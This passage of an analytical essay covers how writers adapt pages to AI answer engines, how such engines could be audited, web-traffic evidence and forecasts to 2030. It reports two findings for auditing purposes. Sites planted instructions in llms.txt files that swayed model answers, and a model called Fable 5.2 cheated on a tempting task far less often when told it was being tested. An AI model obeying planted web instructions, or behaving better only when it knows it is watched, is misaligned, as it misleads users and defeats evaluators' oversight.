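Site owners could publish the same text for people and programs. Anyone could then see a misleading statement, and visitors might report honest mistakes. But programs would have to process menus and advertisements, and people might have to read the repeated names that help a passage make sense on its own. If a site also published a plain copy for programs, auditors would have to check that it matched the page people read.

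Giving people and AI agents the same text would not prevent manipulation. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages for AI agents contained phrases typical of attempts to influence a model, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers. On every model tested, putting instructions in a site's public llms.txt file made answers more likely to follow those instructions, even when the researchers had told the model to treat the site's text as untrusted. But when the instructions are public, anyone can at least find them and complain.

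Saved copies of the pages an engine fetches would show what it received, but they take up space. If an engine read ten pages for each answer and saved 20 kilobytes of text from each, a billion answers a day would require 200 terabytes of storage daily. Keeping a random one in a thousand would cut that to 200 gigabytes, which is cheap, but an auditor investigating a complaint would probably find that the company had not kept the relevant copy. The company could also save every copy for a month and keep the disputed ones longer. These records would reveal what people had asked about, so the company would have to protect them, and some publishers would object to the copying.

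Chen and colleagues also suggest that answer engines fetch pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. Doing this for every answer would at least double the requests to websites. A periodic survey takes far fewer resources, since the researchers' main sweep of popular sites took about two hours on one 16-core computer.

Auditors can also keep their measures secret and change them often. peralice's test suggests why a measure that models can recognize is weak. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For an earlier version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, but a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested could produce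 misleadingly good results on a published test.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a measure and for an honest company to learn what it did wrong. Publishers complained about this after Google's Panda update. Frequent changes also make it hard to compare one year with the next, unless auditors pay to run the old and new measures together for a while. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general standard but release the test cases only after auditors have stopped using them. Companies would then know what auditors expect but couldn't prepare for the specific tests.

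People need to check a random sample of the documents that software has approved, as well as those it has flagged. If 2% of the approved documents have a serious problem, a person would have to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two hours each, that would take about 300 hours. Reading alone may not reveal the problem, because a false claim can be clear and specific. To check the £5 million claim, for instance, an auditor would need invoices or staff records, and most companies won't hand those over unless a law or a contract requires it.

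## What the search record predicts from 2027 on

How far writers adapt to AI will partly determine how hard an auditor's job becomes. People have written for language models for only a few years, but the record from search engines and company reports is much longer. Four patterns recur in that record, and each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI readers.

### Four patterns in the record

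Writers adapt when their income or audience depends on it. Demand Media chose its articles from search data because revenue from Google visitors funded them, and companies with many machine readers used fewer of the negative words listed in 2011. With AI, the incentive depends on how a writer earns money. A software company can gain a customer when a chatbot recommends its product, even if the customer never reads a page about it. Artificial Ignorance's *The Bots Are Reading Along* mentions a case study in which Tally, which makes online forms, got 25% of its new signups from ChatGPT. People tend to publish case studies about successes, so most companies probably gain much less.

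A recipe blog funded by advertisements earns nothing from an AI answer unless someone opens the page. Some publishers instead sell AI companies the right to use their work. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 such agreements since 2023, but think licensing is unlikely to replace all the lost income.

Writers also copy texts they can see ranking well. In one ranking contest, students removed the query's own words from their texts because a text without those words had come first. Answer engines list their sources, so a company can ask the same question every day, see which pages are cited, and copy them. Writers have no such list for training data, so copying should affect text written for AI training much less.

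Countermeasures work for a time. Google's Panda update badly hurt the content farms, and later updates cut affiliate spam in product reviews, though the spam gradually returned between updates. AI companies can also change how their systems choose sources, but writers can then work out what the new version selects. This cycle will probably get faster, because a company can now have a language model rewrite its whole site overnight, whereas Demand Media had to pay a freelancer for every article.

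Adaptation seems to be strongest where quality is hard to check. Few people can test ten pairs of headphones before they believe a review, and Bevendorff and colleagues found that many review pages were little more than lists of affiliate links. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the other three because the researchers did not study a subject where quality is easier to check. The pattern probably still applies to AI readers, since a coding agent can test a command from a manual by running it, but a chatbot can't test a mattress.

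### Machine traffic and AI search

By August 2026, bots were making 60.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to The Stack. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part of its automated traffic. In March, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted that bots would not pass 50% until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

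These figures are a poor measure of how much machines read. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that Cloudflare's measure leaves out apps and video. AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average in 2025, and other bots were already making more requests than people at the start of that year. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, reports that many bots also keep downloading pages that have not changed, which adds up to billions of requests.

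Weiss and colleagues report that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Writers get almost no feedback from training crawlers, so this growth gives them little to adapt to.

People increasingly use AI to search, but it is hard to say how much they use it compared with Google. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT gets about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) notes that the news report of this claim doesn't say where the Google figure came from. Another report put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month but dropped its comparison with search engines as unreliable (Southern, 2026, *Report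 Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

### How many people still visit

The evidence on visits to websites is better. Shi and colleagues used records of American households' desktop computer activity from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. The comparison is rough, because one session can contain many questions and ChatGPT answers some of them without searching the web. Still, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website in those ten months.

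ChatGPT can also reduce visits by replacing ordinary searches. After households started using it, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell by about 39% of the earlier average within 20 to 30 weeks. Households choose when to start, so something else in their lives could have caused part of the drop. When OpenAI opened web search to people without accounts, existing users' ordinary searches did not clearly change overall, though they fell by about 36% in households that had searched less before.

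Two field experiments measured how Google's AI features affect clicks to websites. Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from some of them. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on ordinary results 39.8% less. Links inside the Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. In an experiment with 1,100 people, Stephanie Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lowered the share of searches that led to an outside website by 18.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026).

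The effect on Wikipedia looks much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly did not have Overviews in 2024. Overviews reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5%.

This result is compatible with the 39.8% loss. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Overviews were standard, and Google showed them for only some searches. If Google showed one for 30% of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia, a 39.8% loss on those searches would cut total visits by about 4.8% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.398).

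News publishers report larger losses. Ziff Davis, which owns many websites, said its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites Similarweb data in which US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but that comparison starts in the month of a presidential election, when people read more news than usual.

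One measure improved during 2025. The share of searches with an Overview that ended without a click fell from over 45% in January to 38% in October, according to data AdExchanger cites from Semrush, which sells SEO tools. People may have started clicking more, or Google may have added Overviews to searches that usually lead to a click.

### How AI readers differ from search engines

Crude repetition earns less from language models than it did on AltaVista, so invented evidence is probably the bigger problem now.

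As agents get better at using ordinary pages, a bicycle shop will no longer need to simplify its page so that an agent can find the price of a new chain. But it will still have to compete with the shop next door for the agent's recommendation. Files such as llms.txt will therefore probably matter less by 2030, while edits meant to persuade agents will matter as much as ever.

A company can have one language model draft a page, have another compare it with a competitor's, and repeat this until its own page is rated higher. Search optimizers, by contrast, had to publish a page and wait to see how it ranked. Cheap rewriting also makes it worthwhile to optimize pages on subjects that were too obscure for Demand Media to spend $18 on.

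A writer who can produce only one version of a text will probably write it for Google, which still supplies about 88% of referral traffic, by Weiss and colleagues' count. Wu and colleagues also found that the preferences of engines from three companies overlapped by about 80%. Writers might still not all converge on one style, because some preferences differ. Claude, for example, often rejected product descriptions that ChatGPT favoured.

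AI answers are also less varied than ordinary search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found this in every category of information. The finding is about the answers, so the pages behind them may still vary.

Human visitors used to put some limit on bad pages by leaving, complaining or blocking a site. After its Panda update, Google used data on blocked sites in some rankings. If fewer people open a page, its owner hears fewer complaints and a search company has less evidence that people dislike it. Losing this limit may matter more for shops than for pages funded by advertising, where it was always weak.

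Users may now direct some of that displeasure at the search company. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who had only AI Mode trusted and liked Google's results less, and the share who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. A company that loses users over poor answers has a reason to stop using poor pages, but users can react only to faults they notice.

### Forecasts to 2030

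The forecasts in this table are judgments, and the percentages are rough. They assume that people still publish on the web in 2030 and that AI systems still use what they publish.

| Type of writing | Forecast for the end of 2030 | Likelihood | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial pages | More than 25% of the business pages that AI search retrieves show signs of optimization for answer engines | 75% | A survey with a reliable detector finds 25% or less |
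| Technical documentation | Most popular developer tools use the same wording for people and agents, and change only the format | 65% | In a sample of 100 tools, most have separately worded text for agents |
| Company filings | Companies with many machine readers adjust their tone to suit newer language models more than other companies do | 80% | Several large studies like that of Cao and colleagues find no difference |
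| Scholarship | Discussion of reproducibility grows faster in papers for conferences that allow AI reviews than for those that ban them | 60% | It grows equally fast or more slowly |
| Personal writing | Fewer than a quarter of people who write blogs or newsletters change their style to suit AI | 80% | A broad survey finds that a quarter or more do |

**Commercial pages.** Sellers have the strongest incentive to adapt their pages to machine readers, and rewriting costs them almost nothing. Chu and colleagues' detector already flagged about one in six of the retrieved pages with a last-change date in 2026. The forecast could fail if answer engines start ignoring these edits, or if shopping agents start relying more on prices and specifications than on prose.

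Pages that depend on advertising will probably adapt less, and many may close. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a Reuters Institute survey in which 280 media leaders expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, or about 17% a year. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites had just fallen by 33% in one year, according to the analytics company Chartbeat, so the publishers were predicting that the decline would slow, which may have been too optimistic.

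Exaggeration brings little reward in technical documentation, because a wrong command usually fails. Better models should also have less need for a separately worded version. The main reason for doubt is that a language model can produce one for almost nothing, so companies may publish it even if agents hardly need it.

Agents will almost certainly make up more of the audience, though Cloudflare's forecast seems extreme. Its chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, predicted that bots would generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). The Stack gives the period as five years. Bots already make 60.5% of page requests, but the ratio of bot to human requests would still have to grow about 3.7-fold every year. Cloudflare hopes to charge agents a small fee for each request, so it has an interest in a high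 forecast. But its last forecast was too low, as it expected bots to take until the end of 2027 to outnumber people.

**Company filings.** Investors have used software to read company filings for years, and companies can now test a draft on the same kind of model. The forecast covers only tone, since a company that conceals bad news risks a lawsuit. The effect may be as small as the one that followed the 2011 word list, because a language model can compare a cheerful sentence with the figures beside it. A small study could easily miss an effect of that size, so disproving the forecast would take several large ones.

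**Scholarship.** Researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted, and authors can ask a model to review a draft before they submit it. If AI reviewers keep commenting on reproducibility more often than people do, authors will probably write more about it. This is less likely here because conferences may change their rules often, leaving authors little time to adapt. Even if the forecast comes true, it will be unclear whether more authors publish working code.

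**Personal writing.** Cowen and Gwern want to influence future models, but most people who write about their lives or interests have little to gain from that and no way to tell whether it worked. Claude has cited posts from Artificial Ignorance, whose author writes mainly to work out what to think and has never written a post for AI readers. Many people will use AI to help them write, but that is a separate change from writing for AI readers.

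Personal writers may be more likely to leave the open web than to change their style. In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Donath wrote in 2024 that people might eventually stop writing for the public web and create only for small audiences that AI cannot reach. A complete withdrawal by 2030 is very unlikely (under 5%), because many writers still want strangers to find them. A partial withdrawal by then, meaning that a larger share of new personal writing is behind logins than in 2026, is more likely than not (60%). A survey that found the same or a smaller share would prove this wrong. A larger share would not prove that AI was the cause, since writers also put work behind logins to charge for it.
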